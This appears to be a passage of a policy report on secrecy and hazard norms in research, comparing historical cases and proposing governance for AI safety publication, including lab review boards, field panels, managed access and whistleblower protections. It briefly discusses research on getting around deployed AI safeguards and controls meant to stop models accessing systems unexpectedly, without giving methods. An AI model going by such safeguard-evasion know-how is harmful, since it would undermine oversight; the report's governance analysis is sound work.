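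In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the evaluators had narrow assignments and no access to internal messages. If employees contact Apollo's team without OpenAI's prior approval, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This might deter employees from reporting problems, particularly after the October dismissals. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mowshowitz thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise but welcomed it because OpenAI had let evaluators in voluntarily.

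Apollo used its right to complain in early December, when Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI cannot dismiss Apollo's staff as it dismissed Korbak, but it can decline to renew their access to its unreleased models, which no other organization can provide.

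### Complaints about secrecy

Some people inside the safety community think its secrecy norms do more to exclude newcomers than to prevent harm. Biosecurity researchers linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that also funds much AI safety work, have developed this complaint most fully. They argue that senior people disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, and cannot easily explain their judgements without revealing the danger. Junior researchers therefore can't learn which topics to avoid. Many stick to a short list of approved projects and defer to one large funder, whose cautious staff have little time to talk to them.

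Secrecy can also protect weak arguments from criticism. Some biosecurity advocates propose stockpiling high-grade respirators for a catastrophic pandemic. At $500 each, respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion, not counting storage. To justify the expense, advocates would have to explain which future pathogens make it necessary, and they are reluctant to do so in public. Governments and outside experts then have to trust them or ignore them, and some have become suspicious.

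These critics cite AI safety as the more open field, and its online forums do let a newcomer publicly dispute a senior researcher's argument. But participants can discuss only what someone has posted. A student can test a claim about an open-weight model, but nobody outside OpenAI can check its account of an internal model unless the company grants access. As more of the important evidence concerns unreleased models, newcomers may be shut out even without a formal secrecy norm.

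Conjecture, which defends secrecy, acknowledges that it can hurt productivity and that sharing ideas makes people better at safety research. To limit these harms, it restricts whole projects rather than countless individual ideas, and tells anyone who asks that it is withholding things and why. This helps colleagues understand why Conjecture withholds something, but doesn't let them check the reasoning behind the decision.

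A biosecurity grantmaker replied differently, saying that information hazards are only one cause of the field's opacity. Funders also keep quiet because explaining decisions takes time, they worry about their relationships with donors, and they fear bad publicity. The grantmaker thought these obstacles would be easier to remove than the disagreement over what is hazardous, and that researchers could discuss much more in public without coming close to revealing dangerous details.

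## What the cases show about centralization

The nine cases give mixed support to the idea that hazard norms hold better where a few actors control what researchers need.

| Case | Who held a choke point | How many could publish alone | How violations came to light | Sanction | How long the norm or secret held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1940 | Journal editors, advised by Breit's committee | Very few, once war had closed most foreign journals to the subject | Editors referred papers before printing | None; nobody seems to have refused | About 18 months, then wartime secrecy |
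| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | NIH, as funder | Any equipped laboratory could do the experiments | Rumours and journalists | None for the insulin team; Cline lost grants | Voluntary pause: seven months. NIH's rules: since 1976 |
| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | NIH, but without conditions on publication | Two teams | A government board read the manuscripts | None | Just over three months |
| Academic cryptography, from 1977 | Federal grant agencies, weakly | A few dozen researchers | Authors chose whether to submit papers | None for Gilmore | About ten years of voluntary review |
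| Software flaws, from 2000 | Nobody | Anyone who found a flaw | Early publication is visible; private sales are not | No formal penalty for researchers | Over 25 years, now with shorter deadlines |
| Google's quantum circuits, 2026 | Nobody | Several skilled groups | Schrottenloher published under his own name | None; he received praise | 63 days |
| Encryption weaknesses found by AI, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI, as owners of the models | Two companies, and anyone they told | A rival could stay silent | None known | Still secret in early December |
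| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI, for its own copy only | More than five groups by August | Two students posted a copy | None | About six months |
| AI safety research today | Frontier labs, for unreleased models | Anyone using open-weight models | Employers investigate their staff | OpenAI dismissed three researchers | Unknown to outsiders |

### Which kind of control mattered

The best evidence that central control helps enforce hazard norms comes from American physics in 1940 and NIH-funded biology. The war had left American journals as the main outlet for physics, and NIH could take away grants that Martin Cline needed. Both examples are imperfect, since nobody tested Breit's committee by defying it and NIH did not punish the insulin team in 1977.

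Three other cases count against central control. In 2011 one agency had funded both H5N1 teams and two journals had their papers, yet the request to cut details lasted only a few months. The NSA dealt with only a few dozen academics, mostly on federal grants, and usually got no more than an early look at their papers. Most software researchers have kept to disclosure deadlines although nobody controls them.

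Some of this conflict disappears once we consider what each body could refuse. By December 2011, the flu researchers had already spent NIH's money. In 2025, NIH stopped a whole class of projects within weeks. It was no more dominant as a funder than before, but the work was still under way and NIH was under a presidential order to act. The comparison is imperfect because NIH was stopping experiments in 2025, not finished papers.

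In cryptography, the NSA wanted restraint, but other agencies controlled most of the grants. At the AI companies that found the encryption weaknesses, the managers who wanted secrecy also controlled the models and the staff.

Centralization has five parts, so anyone who picks the relevant part after seeing the outcome can make almost any case fit the explanation. Comparisons within one field are safer because fewer other things differ, and at least one is evidence against the importance of funding. In the late 1970s, most gene-splicing companies followed NIH's guidelines without taking its money. They were under outside pressure because they feared a harsher law, but NIH's control of grants cannot explain their behaviour.

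### Rival explanations

Agreement that a hazard is real predicts compliance better than the number of funders or journals in a field. Physicists in June 1940, biologists in 1974 and most software researchers believed in the danger and held back. But the H5N1 board split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's paper, and most academic cryptographers thought weak ciphers were the greater threat. The argument is partly circular, because the main evidence that a field agrees is often that its members comply.

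Broad agreement on a norm also doesn't stop the few people who reject it. Most of the physicists whom Szilard's group approached in 1939 agreed to its plan, but one laboratory's refusal was enough to wreck it. Few biologists supported what Cline or He Jiankui did. In a field of 200 people, 99% agreement still leaves two whom only a sanction or a lack of means will stop. Central control is therefore most useful against such people.

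People also learn from their own profession what to regard as dangerous. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a computer security researcher who in 2003 published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Publishing such a method was normal in his own field, and he presumably needed nothing from locksmiths, so their disapproval had little force.

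The existence of a fix only partly explains whether a hazard norm holds. A fix mainly reduces how much restraint the norm requires. It helps software researchers accept their norm because it gives the delay an end. But physicists had no defence against a fission bomb and still kept the plutonium papers out of print for five years. Flu researchers had no quick defence against an airborne H5N1 either, and their restraint on publication collapsed.

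How long a secret lasts depends on how quickly others rediscover it, even if everyone who knows it obeys the norm. Google's team kept its circuits secret, but Schrottenloher published comparable ones. Scarce equipment can slow outsiders down, so weaknesses found with unreleased AI models may stay secret for longer.

Fast rediscovery can also weaken obedience, because people stop seeing the point of secrecy, as the Brown students and Gidney did.

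State backing matters mostly when it includes legal power. The H5N1 board and the NSA could only make requests. A Chinese court could imprison He Jiankui, but it acted too late to protect the children whose embryos he had edited. Software security has managed with little state backing.

The cases best fit an explanation in which most compliance comes from researchers agreeing with the norm, and central control constrains those who disagree, but only if whoever holds it is willing to use it before the result exists. How long the protection lasts depends on what outsiders can discover on their own.

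### When publication helps defenders

A field is more likely to agree on secrecy if publication would help attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe call the difference between these two effects the offence–defence balance of knowledge. They ask a series of questions about each result:

- Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or from one another?
- Could they understand it and put it to use?
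- Would defenders already know about the problem, and how many more people would work on it after publication?
- Does an effective defence exist, and how hard is it to get everyone to adopt it?

Publishing a result makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

The case for publication is much stronger for an ordinary software flaw than for Fermi's 1940 measurement of carbon. Attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Once the vendor knows about it, engineers can often fix it completely within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the fix to most users. Publishing the details after that does limited harm.

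German physicists in 1940 could have used Fermi's figure but failed to find it themselves. Nobody had an adequate defence against a nuclear bomb, and knowing how carbon absorbs neutrons would not have helped anyone build a shelter. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly note that, in the 1960s, the design of a uranium enrichment centrifuge did not help anyone build a better bunker. Their analysis therefore supports publishing the flaw and withholding the measurement, regardless of how centralized either field was.

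AI has since made software flaws easier to rediscover, which reduces the extra harm from publishing one. But it also lets many people exploit a flaw from a technical description they could once have done nothing with.

Developers have often borrowed the habits of software security without checking whether disclosure has a similar balance of benefits and harms in AI. OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, criticized the delay of several months, noting that software researchers often wait only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe think the analogy is poor because AI misuse often exploits social habits that no patch can fix, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They tentatively conclude that publication harms security on balance for a significant fraction of AI research. They do not count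 publication's other benefits, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so this is not a general case for secrecy.

They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon do so anyway. They think a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a sensible question for a funder or a government, whose decisions apply to many people, but it is less helpful to a team acting alone. Google might reasonably have wanted every group to withhold its circuits in 2026, but withholding its own could not oblige Schrottenloher to do the same. If one body can decide for the whole field, the best policy for everyone and the best choice for a single team differ less.

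### Experiments on punishment

Economists study enforcement with a public goods game. Each player receives some money and can put part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out. The group earns most if everybody contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own money and free-riding on the others' contributions. Punishing free-riders costs the punisher money, so players are also tempted to leave the punishing to others.

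*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) uses a mathematical model with computer simulations to compare two ways of punishing people who don't contribute. In peer punishment, contributors see who has not paid in and fine them at their own expense. In pool punishment, players pay into an enforcement fund beforehand, much as taxpayers pay for a police force. The simulated players tend to copy whoever earns more, and anyone can sit out the game for a fixed income.

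The result depended on what happened to players who contributed to the pot but not to enforcement. When they went unpunished and the fund was the only means of punishment, one player in seven supported the fund in the long run, while two in seven were free-riders. When the fund fined them too, nearly everyone came to support it, and it displaced peer punishment when players could choose either. But a fund costs money even when there is nobody to punish. With the values used in the simulations, players would earn 2 units each if everyone contributed, and the enforcement fee would take 0.7 units of that.

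People behaved much as the model predicted. Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski (2012), in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, gave eight groups of five a choice between peer punishment and a punishment fund. Players could contribute €0.50 a round, which the experimenters multiplied by 3.1. After the rules changed so that contributors who did not punish also paid fines, a majority supported the fund in 87.5% of the last ten rounds, and peer punishment nearly disappeared. The change also reduced average earnings, by about a third in separate groups that had only the fund.

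Central punishment can also arise because most people would rather not punish others themselves. In the experiment in *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), peer punishment failed to stop free-riding, but groups sustained cooperation when players could transfer their power to punish. Contributors who did not want to use that power gave it to those who did.

How an authority gets its power may also matter. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) tested this with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives. In each round, farmers in groups of about ten divided ten coins, worth roughly half a day's wage, between a private account and a shared one that doubled in value. Some groups had no punishment. The others, after two trial rounds, got a monitor picked from among their members by lottery or secret ballot. The monitor could spend one coin to take three from a player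 who had contributed too little.

Compared with farmers who had no monitor, those with a monitor chosen by lottery contributed 15% more, and those with an elected monitor contributed 25% more. Farmers with elected monitors contributed more from the monitor's first round in office, before the monitor had punished anyone, and elected monitors did not punish significantly more players than those chosen by lottery. The most likely explanation is that people felt more obliged to obey someone they had chosen. In F1000's *Legitimate authority?*, Sigmund compares ordinary peer punishment to "a state of anarchy" and the elected monitor to an early step towards an institution.

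The Ugandan experiment did not include groups with peer punishment, so it cannot show that a central authority works better than peers. Other evidence is less favourable to central authorities. *Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis in which punishment by peers was more effective than punishment by an outside authority. Castillo and Hamman (2021), in *Political Accountability and Democratic Institutions*, found that electing the punisher had only muted effects on how groups did. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* reports that a single punisher can stop players from punishing contributors when information is imperfect, but it found no increase in cooperation.

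### How far this applies to scientists

In the model, central enforcement survives only if the people who neglect it are also punished. NIH does something similar when it holds a university responsible for its researchers, and Greg Kroah-Hartman did so when he banned the whole University of Minnesota from contributing to Linux. Journals face no such pressure, and *PLOS ONE* suffered no known penalty for publishing the horsepox paper.

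The finding about elected monitors fits the history of cryptography, where researchers distrusted the NSA's proposals but accepted a review plan from a group convened by a university association. *Punishment*, a review of the research, adds that sanctions work better when people decide on them by consensus. But consensus among professionals apparently did Yannic Kilcher little harm, so the consensus has to include people whose opinion matters to the offender.

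In the games, a public good grows with each contribution, so a 25% increase is valuable even if some players still contribute nothing. Hazard norms differ because a secret is lost as soon as one person publishes it. Suppose 20 researchers know a result and each has a 5% chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If a respected authority reduced each person's chance by a quarter, to 3.75%, the chance that at least one publishes would fall only to about 53%.

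Leaving the game also has different consequences in research. In the model by Sigmund and colleagues, both kinds of punishment can become established only because players may opt out, and opting out harms nobody. A scientist who gives up a grant or leaves a laboratory can still post a hazardous result. The experiments also involve small sums and many rounds, whereas a researcher may face a single decision that affects a whole career. This makes them better evidence about how fields come to support an authority than about whether it could stop a determined person.

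### The price of central control

Centralized research communities can be less reliable. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, studied published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a human gene. They checked the claims against a large set of automated experiments, whose results no research community had filtered through its own expectations. For 2,493 claims supported by more than one paper, they also measured how unequally the papers were divided among authors. A claim counted as centralized if a few scientists had written most of the papers about it.

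The odds that a claim would replicate were 64% lower for the most centralized communities than for the least centralized. If a claim from one of the least centralized communities had a 75% chance of replicating, a comparable claim from one of the most centralized would have about a 52% chance. Papers that shared authors agreed 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. A widely supported claim was about as unreliable as a claim from a single paper if only a centralized community had studied it.

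This finding is a correlation about who writes papers, not who funds them or can forbid them. It doesn't count against a single funder supporting many independent teams. But secrecy tends to produce the kind of community that Danchev and colleagues warn about, because only a few approved people can see the evidence. For example, other laboratories contradicted the 2013 botulinum findings only after they received the strains.

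Strong enforcement also makes bad norms last longer. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) used a version of the public goods game in which contributing was wasteful, because each unit a player contributed returned only 0.8 units in total to the group of four. Players contributed an average of 0.7 units a round without punishment, but 3.4 units when they could punish one another. In a second experiment, more than half the participants rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate, although it was the best choice for the group.

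The punishers in that experiment were peers, so distributing power does not guarantee wise norms. A central authority's mistakes, however, affect everyone who depends on it. If the NSA had controlled the resources cryptographers needed in 1977, its norm might well have held, and banks and websites might have waited years longer for encryption they could trust. How long a norm lasted is therefore not a reliable measure of whether it did any good.

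Secrecy can also protect the people who control it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that open publication gives outsiders some of the information about AI labs' work that they need to hold the labs accountable.

### Limits of the comparison

Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of five parts of centralization and four rival explanations, especially when several change at once. In 1940, the war closed foreign journals, convinced physicists of the danger and increased the government's power within a few months. Most of the cases are also American, so they provide little evidence about countries where the state can forbid publication more easily.

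Some of the later cases also drew on earlier ones. Biologists worried about mirror life deliberately returned to Asilomar, and OpenAI took its language from software security. A norm may therefore have succeeded or failed partly because people remembered what had happened to an earlier one.

The most serious problem is that the comparison includes only cases that became known. If an intelligence agency keeps nine dangerous results secret and loses control of the tenth, outsiders will hear only about the tenth. IBM's 1974 method of attacking ciphers would once have been missing from any such comparison because hardly anyone knew it existed. Such omissions probably make tightly controlled employers look less effective than they are. But researchers in open fields may also find something dangerous and never write it up, and nobody knows how often that happens.

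## Governance structures that could make hazard norms hold in AI safety research

Frontier labs can already stop most of their staff from publishing a result, but nobody can stop an independent researcher working with an open-weight model. AI safety researchers could narrow that gap in at least six ways, most of which other fields have tried.

| Arrangement | Whom it covers | How a breach comes to light | Sanction | Likely failure |
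|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review board inside a lab | The lab's staff | A paper appears without approval, or the lab traces a leak | Discipline or dismissal | Managers overrule the board, or use it to bury bad news |
| Field-wide advisory panel | Anyone who consults it | Panel members recognize a result they advised against publishing | Colleagues' disapproval | The people most likely to publish never ask |
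| Grant conditions | Grantees, and perhaps their whole institution | The funder reads progress reports and papers | Loss of current or future money | Researchers find another sponsor or need none |
| Checks by conferences and preprint servers | Authors who want that venue | Reviewers or moderators flag a submission | Rejection or a ban | The author posts the paper elsewhere |
| Managed access | People who receive the details | The details turn up outside the group | Loss of access, perhaps a lawsuit | A reader leaks, or an outsider rediscovers the result |
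| Law | Everyone in one jurisdiction | Audits, inspections and reports from staff | Fines, in principle prison | Researchers work abroad or anonymously, or a court strikes the rule down |

### Coverage and strictness

Once one of these checks is reasonably strict, extending it to more people usually does more good than making it stricter.

Suppose 30 organizations each have an independent 2% chance of releasing a certain dangerous result. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. If 24 of them adopt a check that stops nine in ten releases, the chance for each of those 24 falls to 0.2%, and the overall chance falls to 1 − (0.998^24 × 0.98^6), or about 16%. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often AI organizations release hazardous results.

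Most of the remaining risk comes from the six organizations that did not join. Together they have about an 11% chance of a release, compared with less than 5% for the 24 that joined.

| Organizations covered | Releases the check stops | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45% |
| 24 | 9 in 10 | 16% |
| 24 | All | 11% |
| 27 | 9 in 10 | 11% |
| 30 | 8 in 10 | 11% |
| 30 | 9 in 10 | 6% |

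Persuading three of the six outsiders to join would therefore reduce the chance of a release as much as making the check perfect. But a very weak check helps little, however many organizations it covers. If it stopped only half of releases, the chance of one would still be 26% with all 30 organizations taking part.

The outsiders are also likely to be less cautious than average, because organizations that worry about hazards are more willing to join. If each of the six had a 5% chance of releasing the result, the overall chance of release would be about 30% with the original check and 26% with a perfect one. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, makes a similar point about advanced AI. Even if 90% of the groups trying to build it were highly safety-conscious, the other 10% might be the most likely to deploy powerful models.

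The right arrangement depends on who could produce the result. Review boards at a few labs may cover almost everyone who could publish a result that requires an unreleased model. But if a result requires only an open-weight model and a rented computer, most of the people who could publish it are outside those labs.

### Review boards inside labs

Wasil and colleagues propose that each lab set up a catastrophic risk review board, with at least one member from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams. Combined with a questionnaire they also recommend, the process would run roughly as follows:

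1. Researchers contact the board early, ideally while planning a project and before any large training run.
2. Before publishing, they answer questions about misuse, effects on the race between labs, and alternatives to full disclosure.
3. Board members read the abstract, skim the paper and exempt it if it is clearly harmless.
4. Otherwise they study it and advise the lab's leaders to publish it, withhold it or cut some details.

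The proposal estimated that only three to ten decisions would need full review, based on publication rates in 2022, when OpenAI listed 18 publications. It suggested a deadline of about two weeks. Labs have grown since, so a board would now need more people or a narrower remit.

Each lab would decide whether its board could forbid publication or only advise. Leaders who are eager to publish can ignore advice, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that board members may keep quiet if they expect retaliation. A binding vote would help, though the members would still work for the company. Under the proposal, the board would weigh corporate interests as well as catastrophic risks. That seems a mistake, because nobody could then tell whether the board had withheld a paper for safety or for profit. The lab's leaders can make the commercial decision separately and take responsibility for it.

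RAND, an American research institute, has designed a review for its own biosecurity work, including work on AI in biology. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) has researchers assess the hazard while writing a proposal, within eight weeks of starting (or by the midpoint of a shorter project), and again at the end. Repeating the assessment makes sense because a project can become hazardous partway through. Researchers score probability and impact on five-point scales, and the combined score helps determine whether to proceed, limit what they publish or stop. An independent review entity oversees these judgements. But the process starts with researchers' own answers, and a researcher who says at the proposal stage that no hazard is likely skips the remaining questions on that form.

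Review boards would meet less resistance if researchers could still claim credit for papers they withheld. Wasil and colleagues suggest that researchers put a time-stamped copy in an encrypted private repository, with a short statement of why they are withholding it. If another team publishes something sufficiently similar, the first team publishes too and can prove that it had the result first. If no one does within a set time, the first team may publish anyway. In the seventeenth century, the physicist Robert Hooke similarly announced his law of springs as an anagram, which established his claim without revealing the law.

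The repository would reduce *G*, the gain from publishing immediately, as Tate's dated receipts did in 1940. It would help an established scientist more than a student who needs a job soon, because employers could not read the student's paper to judge it. A trusted referee could read the paper and vouch for its quality in a confidential letter.

### Advice from outside

A nonprofit with ten staff can't easily run its own review board, but it could consult a panel that serves the whole field. Even without a panel, a researcher could ask five peers at different organizations before publishing a result in certain agreed areas. Either arrangement protects against one person's bad judgement, but more people learn about the result, and any of them might leak it.

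If several organizations have the same result, a panel can give them all one assessment, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group could for weaknesses in encryption.

But a panel can fall into disuse. Snyder and colleagues, whose work RAND's framework cites, argue that the US government meant its biosecurity board, NSABB, to be on call for help with difficult experiments. But the government rarely consulted the board, which has not offered that help since the H5N1 dispute. Snyder and colleagues propose an independent authority that would give routine technical advice, let people report incidents without punishment, and apply graduated penalties. Researchers would then have a reason to contact it before they were in trouble.

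Independent panel members would be hard to find in a field as small as AI safety, where a panel could easily consist of people who hope to work for the labs they advise. Cryptographers and biosecurity specialists could fill some of the seats, but they would need help judging results about how models learn.

### Funders and publishers

Funders can influence the nonprofits and universities that lab review boards don't cover. Coefficient Giving or the UK AI Security Institute could require grantees to consult the panel before publishing certain kinds of results. They could also extend the rule to everyone at the grantee's institution, as NIH does with its own rules, no matter who paid for the work. They would have to write the condition into the grant at the start.

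A funder can also reward restraint, for example by counting confidential results when deciding whether to renew a grant. But a single large funder's mistakes could affect the whole field, so an outside panel should judge whether a result is hazardous, and the funder should only enforce researchers' duty to consult the panel.

Conferences would be much weaker gatekeepers, as the record of ethics review at NeurIPS suggests. A preprint server is better placed because papers often first become public there. It could hold the few submissions in agreed categories for two weeks while the panel reads them. An impatient author could still post the paper on a personal website, so the hold would mainly catch people who, like McMillan and Abelson in 1940, had not noticed a hazard.

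A questionnaire at submission might catch some of the same people earlier. Wasil and colleagues note that simple checklists have reduced surgical deaths, but warn that researchers may fill in a risk questionnaire as a formality or use it to justify a decision they have already made.

### Sharing details with vetted readers

Managed access suits some AI safety results better than it suited the bird flu papers. If a researcher finds a way around a safeguard that five companies use, mainly those companies need the details, and everyone else can read a summary. The researcher can also set a deadline, since the companies can probably change the safeguard.

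Sharing results only with vetted readers works poorly when the results speed up AI development. The vetted readers would probably include the frontier labs, which are best able to use such results to build more capable models. A researcher who fears faster progress therefore has to withhold the method from the labs too, and few labs would agree to a norm that denied them useful research.

Someone also has to choose who can read the details. A lab that makes this choice can exclude its critics, as it can when it grants access to unreleased models. A government institute or a nonprofit could hold the details instead and publish its criteria for access. It would still struggle to trace a leak if many readers had identical copies, and its main sanction, revoking a reader's access, would come after the leak.

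### What the rules of late 2026 cover

The main American arrangements give nobody the power to stop the publication of a hazardous AI paper. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic set up in 2023, lets its members exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Members could use it to agree on a common publication rule, but the rule would not bind companies outside the forum.

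The White House Accord aims to control models through four layers: internal controls on frontier models, a team to check that those controls work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the company's board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December the six signatories agreed that, by 31 December 2026, each company would form its team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

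The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor with that task might discover that a lab had suppressed a safety finding, but would report it to a committee of the lab's own board. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Binding federal rules looked unlikely in the autumn, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

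California, New York and Illinois have gone further. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. None of the three laws covers a nonprofit or a student working on someone else's model, and New York's also exempts academic research, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

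| Arrangement | Effect on publication | Outside audit | Who has protection for reporting dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | None | No | Nobody |
| White House Accord | None | Voluntary | Nobody, under its four layers |
| California SB 53 | Companies must publish safety information but may redact it | No | Staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | No | Nobody, under the act |
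| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Every year from 2028 | The same kind of staff as in California |

These laws mostly require companies to publish information. Large developers have to explain how they manage catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. Only the right to redact resembles a hazard norm. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) allows a company to remove information to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or its trade secrets. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. New York and Illinois have similar rules.

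Illinois also requires outside auditors to check compliance, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as the law's main departure from the other two. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor and the company cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the findings. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. This gives the public more information than the White House Accord does, but the audit covers the company's safety framework, not its decisions about research papers.

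The state laws may not last in their current form. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), California's and New York's laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge because an executive order directs agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

A government could go further and require a licence to publish certain AI results. In the United States, this requirement would face the constitutional objection that Bernstein raised against the encryption rules. The government would also have to define the restricted results precisely enough to satisfy a court without publishing a guide to them. Law seems better suited to protecting people who report dangers.

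### Who may report a danger

Employees who speak up can lose a great deal. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but that the risks that worried Kokotajlo and others were not yet illegal.

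California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. A protected employee may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Illinois adopted similar protections, but its act gives individuals no right to sue, so it is less clear how a dismissed employee would enforce them.

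The protection also covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that this leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees in other roles. Illinois uses much the same definition, so its law will require outside audits without giving the auditors this protection.

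California's law also limits the recipients of a report to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits outside evaluators such as METR. That omission is important after the OpenAI dismissals, because an evaluator may understand a technical warning faster than a state lawyer would. A federal bill that Luskin describes would also protect contractors and former employees, and would require only that they act in good faith. It was still a proposal in August 2026.

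Adding accredited evaluators to the list would create some risk that an employee could pass on hazardous details while claiming to give a warning. This risk is manageable if evaluators must keep the details confidential. California already exempts employees' reports from its public records law, so an employee can describe a dangerous method to the attorney general without making it public.

### Keeping review honest

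Critics of pre-publication review worry most that reviewers will serve their employer or their government. Google DeepMind's publication delay and the NSA's advice on ciphers give them good reason. A short written list of hazards would make such abuse harder. It could include methods of defeating deployed safeguards and results that would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Reviewers would have to say which item a paper fell under, and at least some of them should come from outside the company.

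A narrow list would probably leave out research that merely speeds up AI. But a reviewer with the power to stop anything that might count as progress could stop almost any paper. Individual organizations can still withhold research that speeds up AI, as Conjecture does.

Even honest reviewers will hold back a lot of harmless work. Suppose two of every 100 papers are dangerous, and reviewers stop 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. On average, they would stop 1.8 dangerous papers and 4.9 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of the stopped papers would be harmless. Authors therefore need a way to appeal to someone other than their managers, as cryptographers had under the 1981 plan for voluntary review.

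Each hold should also expire, perhaps after 90 days, unless the field-wide panel renews it. Wasil and colleagues point out that a lab can always publish later but can never take a result back, which is a good reason for a short delay when reviewers are unsure. But the same argument applies equally at every renewal, so the people who want to extend a hold should have to produce new evidence of danger or show that a fix is on its way.

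Secrecy could also hide a lab's own safety failures, which is a more serious objection in AI than in most fields because the labs study their own products. Reviewers should be able to withhold how a safeguard fails, but not the fact that it failed or how badly. The state laws' redaction rules offer a model, since readers learn that something is missing and roughly why. SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Neither rule is much use if nobody outside the company has seen the original, so an outside evaluator should receive the full version and be free to say publicly that a summary is misleading.

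Finally, none of these structures would bind a laboratory in another country or a researcher who wants nothing from the field. This matters because a handful of outsiders can account for most of the risk, as the coverage calculation shows. An international agreement could bring in more laboratories, but inspectors checking compliance might learn sensitive information and leak it. In the meantime, the field could open the repository, the panel and early warnings about flaws to independent and foreign researchers who agree to short delays. Some would join for the credit or advice. When those who don't join could easily find a result on their own, defenders would do better to spend the delay preparing a fix than to rely on the result staying secret.
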